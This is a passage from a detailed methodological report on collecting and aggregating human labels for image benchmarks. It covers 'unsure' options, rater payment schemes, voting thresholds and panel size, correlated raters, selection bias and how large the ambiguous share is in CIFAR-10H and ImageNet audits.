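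They also tested how much the format matters in practice by choosing which of nine commercial language models should stand in for human raters on 11 text-rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity and relevance. Models chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than models chosen using response sets. However, the researchers had no response sets from the human raters, so they reconstructed them under a range of assumptions about how many people who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. The 31% therefore comes from a partly simulated experiment. The mathematical result relies on their model of how raters choose, but not on the simulated data.

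Letting raters select several answers also makes it easy for them to avoid work by ticking everything. Shah and colleagues proved that no payment rule can guarantee that people select exactly the answers they think possible. Raters lose no pay by ticking everything unless there is a penalty for extra ticks. But any penalty will lead them to leave out an answer with a tiny chance of being right, because ticking it adds almost nothing to their expected pay.

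The researchers' payment rule assumes that people treat very small chances as zero. Some questions have known answers, and on these the rule cuts a rater's bonus by a fixed percentage for each wrong option selected. A rater who leaves out the right option on any of them loses the whole bonus. With a 10% cut, three wrong selections leave 72.9% of the bonus. The rule works only where exactly one option is correct, because it would penalise a rater for accepting two labels that are both correct.

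### Asking raters how sure they are

A rater who selects both "frog" and "cat" may think them equally likely or may strongly favour one. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked raters for probabilities directly. Their 248 raters judged 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with about six raters per image. Each rater gave the most probable class and its probability, could add a second class with its own probability, and ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show.

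The researchers turned each answer into a distribution over the ten classes. If a rater gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the classes the rater had not ruled out. They then averaged the distributions of all raters who saw the image.

Averaging raters' probabilities can make an apparently settled item ambiguous. In an example from Collins and colleagues, every rater is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. If each rater has to choose one class, the vote is unanimous, but the average probability for that class is 51%, well below a 66% threshold. The vote shows which class the raters prefer, but not how weak their preference is.

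Earlier raters had disagreed on most of the images. A rater's first choice matched the CIFAR-10 label about 84% of the time, and one of the top two choices matched it 92% of the time. So in about 8% of the answers, the CIFAR-10 label was the rater's second choice, which a form allowing only one answer would not have recorded.

Raters in this study needed a median of 32 seconds per image to give the extra information, while the earlier raters for the dataset CIFAR-10H, who each chose one class, needed about 1.8 seconds. Six raters together therefore spent about 192 seconds on an image, more than twice the 92 seconds that 51 people spent in total on a typical CIFAR-10H image.

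It is not clear that the probabilities are worth the time they take to collect. Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on the full answers and on a reduced version that kept only each rater's top two classes, weighted equally. The average error measure was slightly lower with the full answers (1.281 against 1.300), but each figure has a margin of about 0.06. The researchers estimate that six raters could supply the reduced version in 77 seconds. Much of the benefit may come from letting people name a second class. These results concern training data, though, and someone building a benchmark may care more about whether the probabilities are accurate. Collins and colleagues point out that "50%" may not mean the same thing to every rater.

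### What an unsure vote can mean

An "unsure" option is a much quicker way to ask about confidence, but a rater can choose it for at least three reasons. They may not see enough of the object, as when an animal is a dark shape behind branches. They may not know the class, such as ImageNet's "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet that many people could not name. Or they may see the object clearly and know the word but find that the class does not fit the image, as with a drawing of a bird.

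If all three raters answer "unsure", the builders cannot tell whether the item needs a sharper picture, a more knowledgeable rater or a clearer rule.

Humblot-Renaux, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *Underwater Uncertainty*, used a form that partly separates the reasons. Three marine biologists and three computer vision researchers labelled 3,290 images of the seabed off northwestern Denmark, where the water is often cloudy. They could answer "sand", "stone" or "bad". An image counted as "stone" if stones and boulders covered more than 30% of the seabed. Raters were to answer "bad" if they could not classify an image with confidence because of poor image quality, cloudy water or similar problems.

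The six raters agreed unanimously on 73.9% of the images. On 209 images (6.4%), no answer got more than three votes, so these would be ambiguous under a 66% rule, which requires four votes out of six. "Bad" was the most common answer on 179 images, after the researchers broke ties at random. If the "bad" images also count as having no seabed label, the share without one rises to between 6.5% and 11.8%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

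A separate answer for poor images makes some splits easier to interpret. In one fairly clear image with small stones scattered over the seabed, four raters chose sand and two chose stone. Nobody called it bad, so the difficulty was probably in judging the 30% limit. Another image got two votes for each answer, so the raters disagreed even about whether they could see enough to judge.

That kind of disagreement was common. All six raters agreed on roughly three quarters of the sand images, but they unanimously called only six images "bad". One computer vision researcher called more than 14% of the images bad, usually in less than a second, while the raters who used the answer least tended to take longer to choose it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no clear link between a rater's profession and how they answered. The number of "bad" votes an image gets therefore depends partly on how willing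 its raters are to judge in poor conditions, even when the form defines the answer.

### Whether the option improves the votes

*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) studies when it is worth letting workers answer "unsure." If confident workers are usually more accurate, the remaining votes will be better. But benchmark builders have to pay for unsure votes too, or workers will guess instead of admitting doubt. The same budget therefore buys fewer definite answers.

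If workers answer a yes/no question with average accuracy μ, the number of votes needed for a reliable majority grows in proportion to 1/(2μ − 1)². If only workers with an accuracy of at least T answer, and they make up a share η of the crowd, the cost, including payment for the unsure votes, grows in proportion to 1/((2T − 1)²η).

In a weak crowd with an average accuracy of 55%, the first expression is 100. If 30% of the workers reach 75%, the second is about 13, so offering the option is much more efficient. In a good crowd with an average of 80%, the first expression is 2.8. If 20% of the workers reach 90%, the second is 7.8, so restricting answers to them is less efficient. These figures ignore constant factors and assume the ideal case in which the less accurate workers are exactly the ones who decline.

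Ding and Zhou tested an unsure option only on simulated workers, whose average accuracy was 52%. The option reduced the number of workers needed, most of all when their abilities varied widely. They also cite experiments with people by Zhong, Tang and Zhou (2015), in which an unsure option improved label quality.

Their model assumes that every question is equally hard and has a correct answer, so it treats an unsure vote as evidence only about the worker, not about the picture. But for the picture of a possible Thanksgiving dinner in CATS4ML, "unsure" was arguably the best answer, and keeping only the confident votes would have produced a clear yes.

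Payment affects how often people use the "unsure" option. Ding and Zhou warn that if an unsure vote earns as much as a label, workers may choose it every time. One alternative they describe pays a fixed amount for "unsure", a larger amount for a label that matches the group's final answer, and nothing for a label that does not. This has a drawback for a study of ambiguity, because raters would earn more by predicting what others will say and might converge on an answer that few of them believe.

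Shah and Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2014) instead ties payment to questions with known answers. In its example, there are three such questions, and the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. "I'm not sure" leaves the reward unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Doubling makes an answer worthwhile only if the worker is more than 50% confident. For a yes/no question, the builders need a higher threshold, since a guess has a 50% chance of being right. If a correct answer multiplies the reward by 4/3, workers who want to maximise their pay should answer only when they are more than 75% confident.

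The scheme also makes overusing "unsure" unprofitable. Someone who skips all three questions keeps only the initial 10 cents out of a possible 80. They would earn 40 cents if the 80 were divided equally among the questions and each skip earned half pay. The scheme also defines "unsure" as confidence below a stated level, instead of leaving its meaning to each rater's caution. But it does not show why a rater is unsure, and the risk of losing everything may make some people more cautious than the theory assumes.

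### Counting the unsure votes

Once the votes are in, the builders can treat "unsure" as a third answer, leave it out of the total, or count it as a "no". Suppose that ten raters judge each of 100 image-label pairs, and that the pairs fall into six groups with identical votes. A 66% rule then gives these results:

| Pairs | Yes | No | Unsure | Unsure as a third answer | Unsure left out | Unsure counted as no |
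|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 | 1 | 8 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 3 | ambiguous | yes | ambiguous |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | ambiguous | ambiguous | no |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 | ambiguous | yes | no |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous |
| **Ambiguous share** | | | | **40%** | **20%** | **25%** |

The ambiguous share doubles or halves depending on the counting rule, even though the raters' answers stay the same. Parrish and colleagues used the first of these rules, so their 38.5% would have been the same or, more probably, lower if they had left out unsure votes.

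Counting "unsure" as "no" makes sense if the builders want to know whether raters can confirm a label and would rather miss a true label than accept a false one. Some forms do this by default. In ImageNet's grids, a rater could only select an image or leave it unselected, so leaving it unselected out of doubt counted the same as being certain that the class was absent.

Leaving out unsure votes is reasonable when the raters who cast them do not know the class, since they have no evidence either way. It is harder to defend when the picture lacks the necessary information. In the group with two yes votes and eight unsure votes, leaving out the unsure votes produces a unanimous "yes" from two people, while counting them as "no" produces a clear "no". Builders who leave them out can avoid labels that rest on so few votes by requiring a minimum number of definite answers. With a minimum of five,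 the five pairs in that group would be ambiguous again, and the ambiguous share would rise from 20% to 25%.

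## Choosing the number of raters, the pool and the threshold

A minimum number of definite answers doesn't tell the builders how many people to ask. Part of that decision is arithmetic. Suppose that a share p of all the people who might rate an item would answer yes, and everyone else would answer no. The builders see only the votes of the n people they ask. If those people come at random from the population and answer independently, the chance of exactly k yes votes is

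P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n raters. Adding these probabilities from the required number of votes up to n gives the chance of a clear yes. With five votes, a 66% rule requires four yes votes, so at p = 0.6 the chance is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or 34%. The table gives the chance of a clear yes for five votes and for the 19 and 33 planned in CATS4ML.

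| Share who would say yes | 5 votes, 4 needed | 19 votes, 13 needed | 33 votes, 22 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.8% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 33.7% | 30.8% | 27.6% |
| 75% | 63.3% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

More votes help the items in the bottom two rows. An item that 75% of people would accept misses the threshold more than a third of the time with five raters, but only a tenth of the time with 33.

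When 60% of people would say yes to an item, its chance of getting a label falls as the panel grows, from about 13% with 100 votes to below one in 10,000 with 1,000, because the observed share gets closer to 60%, which is under the threshold. Any label such an item gets from a small panel is due to chance, and sometimes it is the wrong one. For example, five raters produce a clear no 8.7% of the time. An evenly split item gets a yes or no label 37.5% of the time with five votes and 8.0% of the time with 33.

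These two effects can cancel out, leaving the ambiguous share of the whole benchmark unchanged. Suppose 1,000 items fall into four groups. The table shows how many would be ambiguous on average.

| Items | Share who would say yes | 5 votes | 19 votes | 33 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 49 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 75% | 70 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 60% | 58 | 68 | 72 | 100 |
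| 100 | 50% | 62 | 83 | 92 | 100 |
| **1,000** | | **239** | **187** | **184** | **200** |

From 19 votes on, the total number of ambiguous items hardly changes, and with unlimited votes it rises slightly. More votes do change which items are counted as ambiguous, which a builder who watched only the total might miss. With five votes, half of the ambiguous items are ones that at least 75% of people would accept, but with 33 votes, only about a tenth are.

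### The same rule with different panels

Votes come in whole numbers, so a 66% rule usually demands more than 66%.

| Votes | Needed for a label | Actual threshold | Chance of a clear yes if 75% would say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 66.7% | 83.1% |
| 7 | 5 | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| 14 | 10 | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| 19 | 13 | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| 33 | 22 | 66.7% | 90.1% |

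Going from three raters to five makes this item less likely to get a label, and so does going from six to 14. With three raters and a 66% threshold, every item gets a label, even one that divides the pool evenly, because at least two of three yes/no votes always match. With a 67% threshold, all three raters would have to agree.

Two benchmarks with the same stated threshold but different panel sizes may have different ambiguous shares solely because of rounding. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) deals with the same problem in labels for how difficult a prompt is for a language model, based on how often the model succeeds. Its experiment compares one estimate from 128 attempts with four estimates from 32 attempts each. The comparison is fair only because a nominal 10% threshold rounds down to 9.375% at both sizes. Most other pairs of sizes would have produced two different thresholds.

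### How many votes it takes to find the majority

A builder might want to know only which answer most people would give. The vote share of n independent raters has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For that interval to stop short of one half, the panel needs about

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

votes. Putting 0.66 in place of 0.5 gives the number needed to tell which side of the supermajority threshold an item is on.

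| Share who would say yes | Votes to tell it from 50% | Votes to tell it from 66% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12 | 89 |
| 60% | 92 | 256 |
| 55% | 380 | 79 |
| 51% | 9,600 | 43 |

These estimates are low. At p = 0.6, about half of all panels of 92 will give a share below 60%, and their intervals will include one half. The builders would need about 194 votes to have an 80% chance of showing the majority.

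For the item in the bottom row, finding out which answer has the majority takes 9,600 votes, which no benchmark builder will pay for, but showing that the item falls short of 66% takes only 43. At p = 0.6, a panel of a thousand raters would show both that most people say yes and that the item is ambiguous under the rule, so it can get a label only if the threshold is lowered.

The threshold sets how large a dissenting minority the builders will overrule, and they should choose it on that basis. A 66% rule accepts labels that up to a third of people would reject. An 80% rule with 33 raters requires 27 votes. Under that rule, a label that 90% of people accept would pass 96% of the time, compared with 25% for a label that 75% accept. With an odd number of raters, a simple majority rule labels an item at random when people are evenly split on it.

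### When raters are not independent

The figures so far assume that each vote adds new information. It adds less if the members of a panel share something that other possible raters lack, such as an employer's training. Imagine drawing many panels for the same photograph, each from a different office, and let ρ be the correlation between the votes of two people on the same panel. The variance of the panel's vote share is then p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In other words, n correlated votes are as informative as

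n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of votes. With ρ = 0.1, five votes are worth 3.6, 19 are worth 6.8, and 33 are worth 7.9. A thousand are worth 9.9, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 1/ρ, which here is 10. Recruiting from a second office would do more good than doubling the panel from the first.

The formula applies when the influences shared within a panel differ between panels and would average out over many of them. If every panel has the same influence, p itself shifts, and more votes make the wrong label look certain. Suppose only 30% of people would accept a label unaided, but the form displays a machine's mistaken "yes", and 60% of raters go along with it. The share of yes votes becomes 60% plus 30% of the remaining 40%, or 72%. A panel of 33 will then return a clear but wrong yes about 81% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 almost always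 will. The second CATS4ML task displayed a machine's answer in this way, although nobody has measured how many raters followed it.

A shared background can have the same effect. A British panel might unanimously reject "robin" for a photograph of an American robin, because the British robin is a different, smaller bird. If the class refers to the American species, asking more British raters will not correct the label.

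Adding more items doesn't remove raters' shared habits. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied this in benchmarks where language models score other AI systems' answers. Some of the error comes from individual judges favouring particular systems, and only adding more judges reduces that part. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, two judges scoring 30 items were as reliable as one judge scoring 77. A single judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of items. Judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so a panel drawn from one family is less independent than its size implies. The form of the question also matters, because when judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one, the maximum reliability of a single judge rose enough that one was sufficient.

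Anand's judges are models, but the arithmetic also applies to human raters. In CATS4ML, the same five Canadians cast all the Canadian votes, and adding images would not have made them more representative of Canada.

### Asking the same person twice

A 60% yes vote can arise in two ways. Either 60% of raters would always say yes and 40% would always say no, or every rater is undecided and says yes six times out of ten. A single round of votes looks the same in both cases. If the builders show the picture to the same raters again, nobody changes their answer in the first case, while 48% do in the second (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The disagreement in the first case is stable, and no amount of checking will remove it. In the second, the raters may lack information that a sharper image or a clearer definition could supply.

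Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Confusion is Real*. The paper is mainly about GRAPHIC, a method for mapping which classes a neural network confuses. GRAPHIC led them to the man, woman, boy, girl and baby classes of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. They asked 31 people to label images from these classes in five questionnaires of 100 questions each. About a third of the images were repeats, and people gave a repeated image a different label 17% of the time.

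Accidental clicks seem to explain little of this. Participants identified at most two slips per 100 images in their own answers. They may have missed some, but the rate would have to be several times higher to produce 17%. Participants who remembered an image could have repeated their earlier label, so people's judgments may be less stable than the 17% suggests.

The share of participants who changed their answer also varied widely between images. For one picture of a boy, which people labelled boy, girl or woman, it was 71%. Choosing at random among three labels would produce a change 67% of the time, so the first answers to this picture were almost no help in predicting the second. The share who chose "boy" rose from 42% to 61% between the two showings. For a picture of a girl, 48% changed their answer and the share who were right fell from 39% to 23%. With only 31 people, some of that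 change is chance, but a benchmark builder who had asked only once would have recorded a different leading answer or margin depending on the day.

A second vote from the same person helps diagnose what kind of disagreement a class produces, but it should not count as an extra rater. Otherwise, someone who always says yes would add two yes votes, and the panel would seem larger than it is. Repeating a sample of the items is enough for this diagnosis and costs less than repeating all of them.

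### Choosing items by their vote share

Benchmark builders often use votes to decide which images to include, and this creates a bias that is easy to miss. ImageNet-V2 is the best-known example.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to find out whether models had overfitted to the old one. They collected new photographs from Flickr and showed them to workers in the same kind of grid that ImageNet's builders had used. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected an image for its class is called its selection frequency, which is the same as the vote share. They then drew three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool and removed wrong labels by hand.

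| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in average model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The change is relative to the original validation set. Two sets of correctly labelled photographs from one source differ by 14 points in accuracy, about the same as the gap between most of the convolutional networks of the previous several years. Models do better on images that people agree about, so a stricter voting threshold produces an easier benchmark.

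*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias in the first row's comparison to the matching of images by selection frequency. About ten votes per image measure that frequency with error, so the same measured value can correspond to different true frequencies in different pools. The comparison had seemed fair, and Recht and colleagues had concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that models generalized poorly to them.

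An invented example shows how. Suppose images come in two kinds, with true selection frequencies of 50% and 80%. The original benchmark has already been through a vote, so 80% of its images are of the better kind. Among fresh photographs from the web, only 20% are. The builders take images from both pools that exactly seven out of ten workers selected. An image of the weaker kind gets seven votes 11.7% of the time, and one of the better kind 20.1% of the time. Weighting these chances by the make-up of each pool gives:

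| | Original benchmark | Fresh photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured frequency of the chosen images | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the chosen images that are of the weaker kind | 13% | 70% |
| True average frequency of the chosen images | 76% | 59% |

The two selections match exactly on the votes used to choose them, but the labels of the new images are much less certain. Models would score lower on these images even if the models had no flaws. Using one set of votes to choose images and another to describe them avoids this problem. Votes from a second group of ten workers would have revealed the gap between 76% and 59%.

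The same bias makes rater agreement look too high when builders report it for the settled items using the same votes that settled them.

Benchmark builders often save money by asking five people first and adding more only when those five votes don't produce a label. This gives an item two chances to cross the threshold. If 60% of people would accept an item, and the builders add 14 votes when the first five don't settle it, the item ends up as a clear yes 46% of the time and a clear no 9% of the time, so it gets a label in 55% of cases. It would get one in only 32% of cases if the builders collected all 19 votes before checking the result. They can keep the saving by making the first stage stricter, for example by stopping after five votes only if all five agree.

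Splitting the votes into separate panels and applying the threshold to each can make the labels less reproducible. In the experiment with 128 attempts per prompt, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* reports that one estimate from all 128 gave more reproducible labels than a rule requiring four blocks of 32 to agree. When the question and the pool stay the same, it is better to combine the votes and apply the threshold once.

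### More items or more raters

Every additional rater costs money that could have gone to more items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to split a fixed budget of N × K ratings between the number of items (N) and the number of raters per item (K). They fitted a statistical model to existing datasets with several ratings per item and used it to simulate new ratings. They also simulated two AI models. Model A answers exactly as the human raters do, and model B does the same with some random noise added. A good split reliably shows that A is better than B.

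The best split depends on how the evaluation scores the models. It can use accuracy against the most common human answer, or the distance between the model's label distribution and the raters'. For each score, the table gives the smallest budget tested that separated A from B at the 5% significance level, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Collection | Accuracy | Distance between distributions |
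|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore advise collecting more items if the models will be scored against the majority answer, and using more raters if the full range of opinion matters. They think the usual three to five raters are often too few, and recommend more than ten to capture that range.

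This advice comes from a simulation and may not carry over to image classifiers. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because model B has the same kind of noise on every item. A real image classifier may be good at birds and bad at canoes, and eight pictures would not reveal it. The accuracy result also depends on how the simulated models behave. They also answer K times per item, and a larger K makes their most common answer more stable, which hides model B's noise. This effect would not occur with a classifier that gives one fixed answer to each picture. Pandita and colleagues say they have not checked the simulation against newly collected ratings.

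Ranking two models is also a different goal from settling the label of each item. Using one rater per item may be the cheapest way to rank models, but it can't show what share of the items is ambiguous.

The simulation treated ratings of different items as unrelated, but in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating. DICES suits this because all 123 of its raters judged all 350 conversations. The researchers resampled the real ratings in two ways, either picking new raters for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's ratings of different conversations, or using the same set of raters for every conversation.

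Including raters' habits raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100 for a score based on the average distance between label distributions. The study tested no number above 100, so the best number could be higher. For accuracy it stayed at 40, but the evidence at the same budget of 5,000 ratings weakened, with the p-value rising from 0.019 to 0.045. In the collection of toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. Ignoring habits makes a benchmark seem more precise than it is, for the same reason that ignoring correlation between votes does.

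This second study also casts doubt on the rule that accuracy calls for few raters. It still found one rating per item best for the toxic comments, but it found 40 best for DICES and 100 for D3code, where the first study had found one or two. The two simulations differ in how they add noise and draw ratings, and the disagreement shows how much the answer depends on such choices.

Both studies use ratings of text, mostly about whether it is toxic, unsafe or offensive. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) instead uses three collections of dialogue with emotion labels, and measures how much each additional vote on an item improves predictions. In one collection, the first additional vote reduced the error score by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on a few. Returns probably diminish for images too,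 but the specific numbers of raters should not be carried over to an image benchmark. A builder would get better figures from a pilot with 30 or more votes on each of a few hundred of the benchmark's own images.

### Who is in the pool

The share p depends on the population the raters are drawn from. Suppose 90% of one group would accept a label and 50% of another would. In a pool with equal numbers from each, p is 70%, and with enough votes the item gets a label. If the second group makes up four fifths of the pool, p is 58% and the item is ambiguous. Neither result is a mistake, so the builders have to decide whose answer the benchmark should represent before they can say that a panel is large enough.

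Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the groups differ. In the first CATS4ML task, average differences between countries were small. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied a more contentious question. Its dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, and raters judged how harmful each was, to themselves and to others, on a five-point scale. The researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. After removing careless raters, they had 637 people and about 32 ratings per image.

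Agreement was low, with a coefficient of 0.24, partly because the researchers favoured images on which earlier votes had split. Each image already had six votes, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained in safety policy. Because of this selection, the 0.24 is weak evidence of how much raters would agree on generated images in general.

The harm that raters reported for themselves differed measurably between groups. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. For the youngest raters compared with the oldest, it was only 0.503. When raters estimated the harm to others, the figures for gender and race fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

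Most of the disagreement was within groups. Agreement was 0.25 among women and 0.24 between women and men. The clearest exception was Black raters aged 18 to 27, whose agreement was 0.33 with one another and 0.24 with everyone else, but even they disagreed among themselves far more than they agreed. Balancing a pool by gender, age and ethnicity makes it more representative, but it will not get raters to agree on many of the items that split them.

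The choice of raters changes the outcome for some images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks with five raters, drawn either from one group or from everyone else. Among 450 images that might show bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other people usually passed. That is about 6% of these images, a small share but a serious one if the benchmark is meant to find biased pictures. There is less reason to expect group differences on questions such as whether a photograph shows a muffin, and DIVE provides no evidence on them.

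Agreement among raters with the same training can be misleading. On images that might show bias, the policy-trained raters often passed pictures that the larger pool considered harmful. The researchers did not record who the policy raters were, so either their training or their backgrounds could explain the gap. Five people trained on the same guidelines may agree because the guidelines are clear or because all five overlook the same things, and we can't tell which from their vote share.

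Even a pool as large as DIVE's cannot show what each group thinks of a particular image. It provides about 32 ratings per image across 30 groups, or about one person per group, so group differences appear only as averages over many images. Estimating one group's yes share for one image to within ten percentage points would take about 96 people from that group, or nearly 2,900 ratings per image for all 30 groups. A builder who wants labels that hold within each group can practically distinguish only two or three groups, and has to choose them based on what the labels are about.

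## How large the unsettled share is in other image benchmarks

The 38.5% unsettled share in CATS4ML comes from pictures that contest entrants chose to confuse a machine. The share is usually much smaller in other image benchmarks. But image selection, question wording and vote counting differ between benchmarks, so few of the figures are directly comparable.

### Ten distinct classes and 51 votes per image

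CIFAR-10H is the clearest contrast with CATS4ML. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Workers saw each image surrounded by the ten class names and clicked one, with no "unsure" option. Each person labelled 200 images, 20 from each class, with an obvious picture every 20 images as an attention check. After dropping 14 people who failed the checks, the researchers had 511,400 labels from 2,557 people, or 47 to 63 per image.

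These workers agreed on most images. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, calculated what share of an image's votes went to its most popular class. The average over all the images was 95.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. These two numbers limit how many images a 66% rule could leave ambiguous. If the standard deviation is s, the share of images that are at least d points below the average cannot exceed

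s² / (s² + d²)

An image below 66% agreement is at least 29.4 points below the average, so at most 8.4% of the images can be ambiguous. The real share is probably much lower, because reaching 8.4% would require every ambiguous image to be just under the threshold and all the others to have the same agreement, about 98%. A similar calculation shows that at most 40% of the images can have less than 90% agreement.

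This is high agreement for pictures only 32 pixels on a side. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because they expected its low resolution to produce varied answers. People make so few errors on sharp pictures of classes that don't overlap that a modest number of votes would show almost no disagreement. The researchers also noted that CIFAR-10 includes images near the boundary between two classes, which more carefully curated collections leave out.

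Most of the lost detail doesn't matter because the classes are so different from one another. A dog's breed may be unclear in a tiny picture, but there is rarely any doubt about whether the animal is a dog or a frog. The class list also excludes some awkward cases, such as pickup trucks. Every image was already in the benchmark under one of the ten class names, so workers seldom saw a picture that fitted none of them.

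Workers had no "unsure" option, which probably lowers the ambiguous share a little, because an image looks settled if most of the workers who couldn't tell guessed the same class.

Raters can settle on a label that contradicts the official one. Schmarje and colleagues show a row of pictures that CIFAR-10 labels "cat". The share of workers who agreed with that label ranges from 100% to 4%, and a majority vote would relabel four of the pictures as a dog, a frog or a deer.

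### ImageNet, relabelled

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so its labels should be harder to settle. Its builders had already removed images that failed a vote, but researchers who relabelled it still found many they couldn't label.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reassessed ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and named the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". Six models proposed labels for each image. When all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five raters saw each image with up to eight proposed labels side by side. For each label, they answered yes if they were 95% sure it was present, no if 95% sure it was absent, and maybe otherwise. The researchers combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how often each rater makes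 mistakes and weights their votes accordingly.

At the end, 3,163 images had no label, which is 6.3% of the validation set and 12.7% of the images that people judged. The first percentage is lower because the validation set also includes images that were counted as settled when six models agreed with the old label, although no new rater looked at them. Beyer and colleagues found that recent models had learned the quirks of ImageNet's labelling, so the models' agreement with the old label is weak evidence that people would agree with it too.

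An image may also have no label because all five raters agreed that none of the proposed labels fitted, rather than because they disagreed. This may have happened often. When trained annotators relabelled 625 of the ImageNet classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), they found no correct class for about 5% of the images.

The 6.3% also depends on two decisions by the researchers. Because identifying animals often requires expert knowledge, they counted each animal image's original label as a sixth rater's vote, which may have settled some images on which the other five raters were split. They also chose how much support a label needed, and a stricter cut-off would have left more images without a label.

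In another audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an algorithm flagged images whose labels looked wrong, and five Mechanical Turk workers checked each one. The workers reached no consensus on about 11% of these images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an overview of such audits.

For the same audit, at least two experts then reviewed each of 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of which had been flagged. They initially disagreed on 438, so the unsettled share was 22.6% before they discussed these images and zero afterward. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, 14 times as long as the crowd workers.

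Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, used experts from the start. Three of the researchers spent three months reviewing 182,597 labels that 72 models had proposed for 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. They sorted the labels into correct and incorrect, but some fitted neither category. For example, one photograph could show a "lakeshore" or a "seashore", because viewers can't tell whether the water is a lake or the sea.

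The published labels have a third category, "unclear", for such cases. TensorFlow, a software library that distributes the labels for 20,000 of the images, defines it as a lack of consensus among the experts. Each label is judged separately, so an image can have one unclear label and another that is plainly correct. Counting the images with an unclear label would therefore overstate how many have no clearly correct label, and Shankar and colleagues give neither number.

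After further training, the experts reviewed 2,000 of the images again and changed existing labels on 239 of them (12%). They attributed the changes to a better grasp of the fine distinctions between classes.

TensorFlow's current version also includes corrections from researchers who reviewed the mistakes a few top models were making in 2022, when the best models chose an accepted label on about 97% of the images. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, and some of the models' answers were valid labels that the expert panel had missed. The reviewers still found many of the answers obviously wrong, and the researchers published 68 images on which models made major errors as a separate test. Labels were least reliable on the images that still separated the best models, although most of the benchmark had been settled for years.

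### Collecting votes until people agree

All of these projects planned a similar number of votes for every image they sent to raters. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) collected more votes only where people disagreed. They studied how image generators sometimes draw two meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "bat" or "trunk", at once. Most of their 104,450 images came from giving each of 171 such words to each of 11 generators 50 times.

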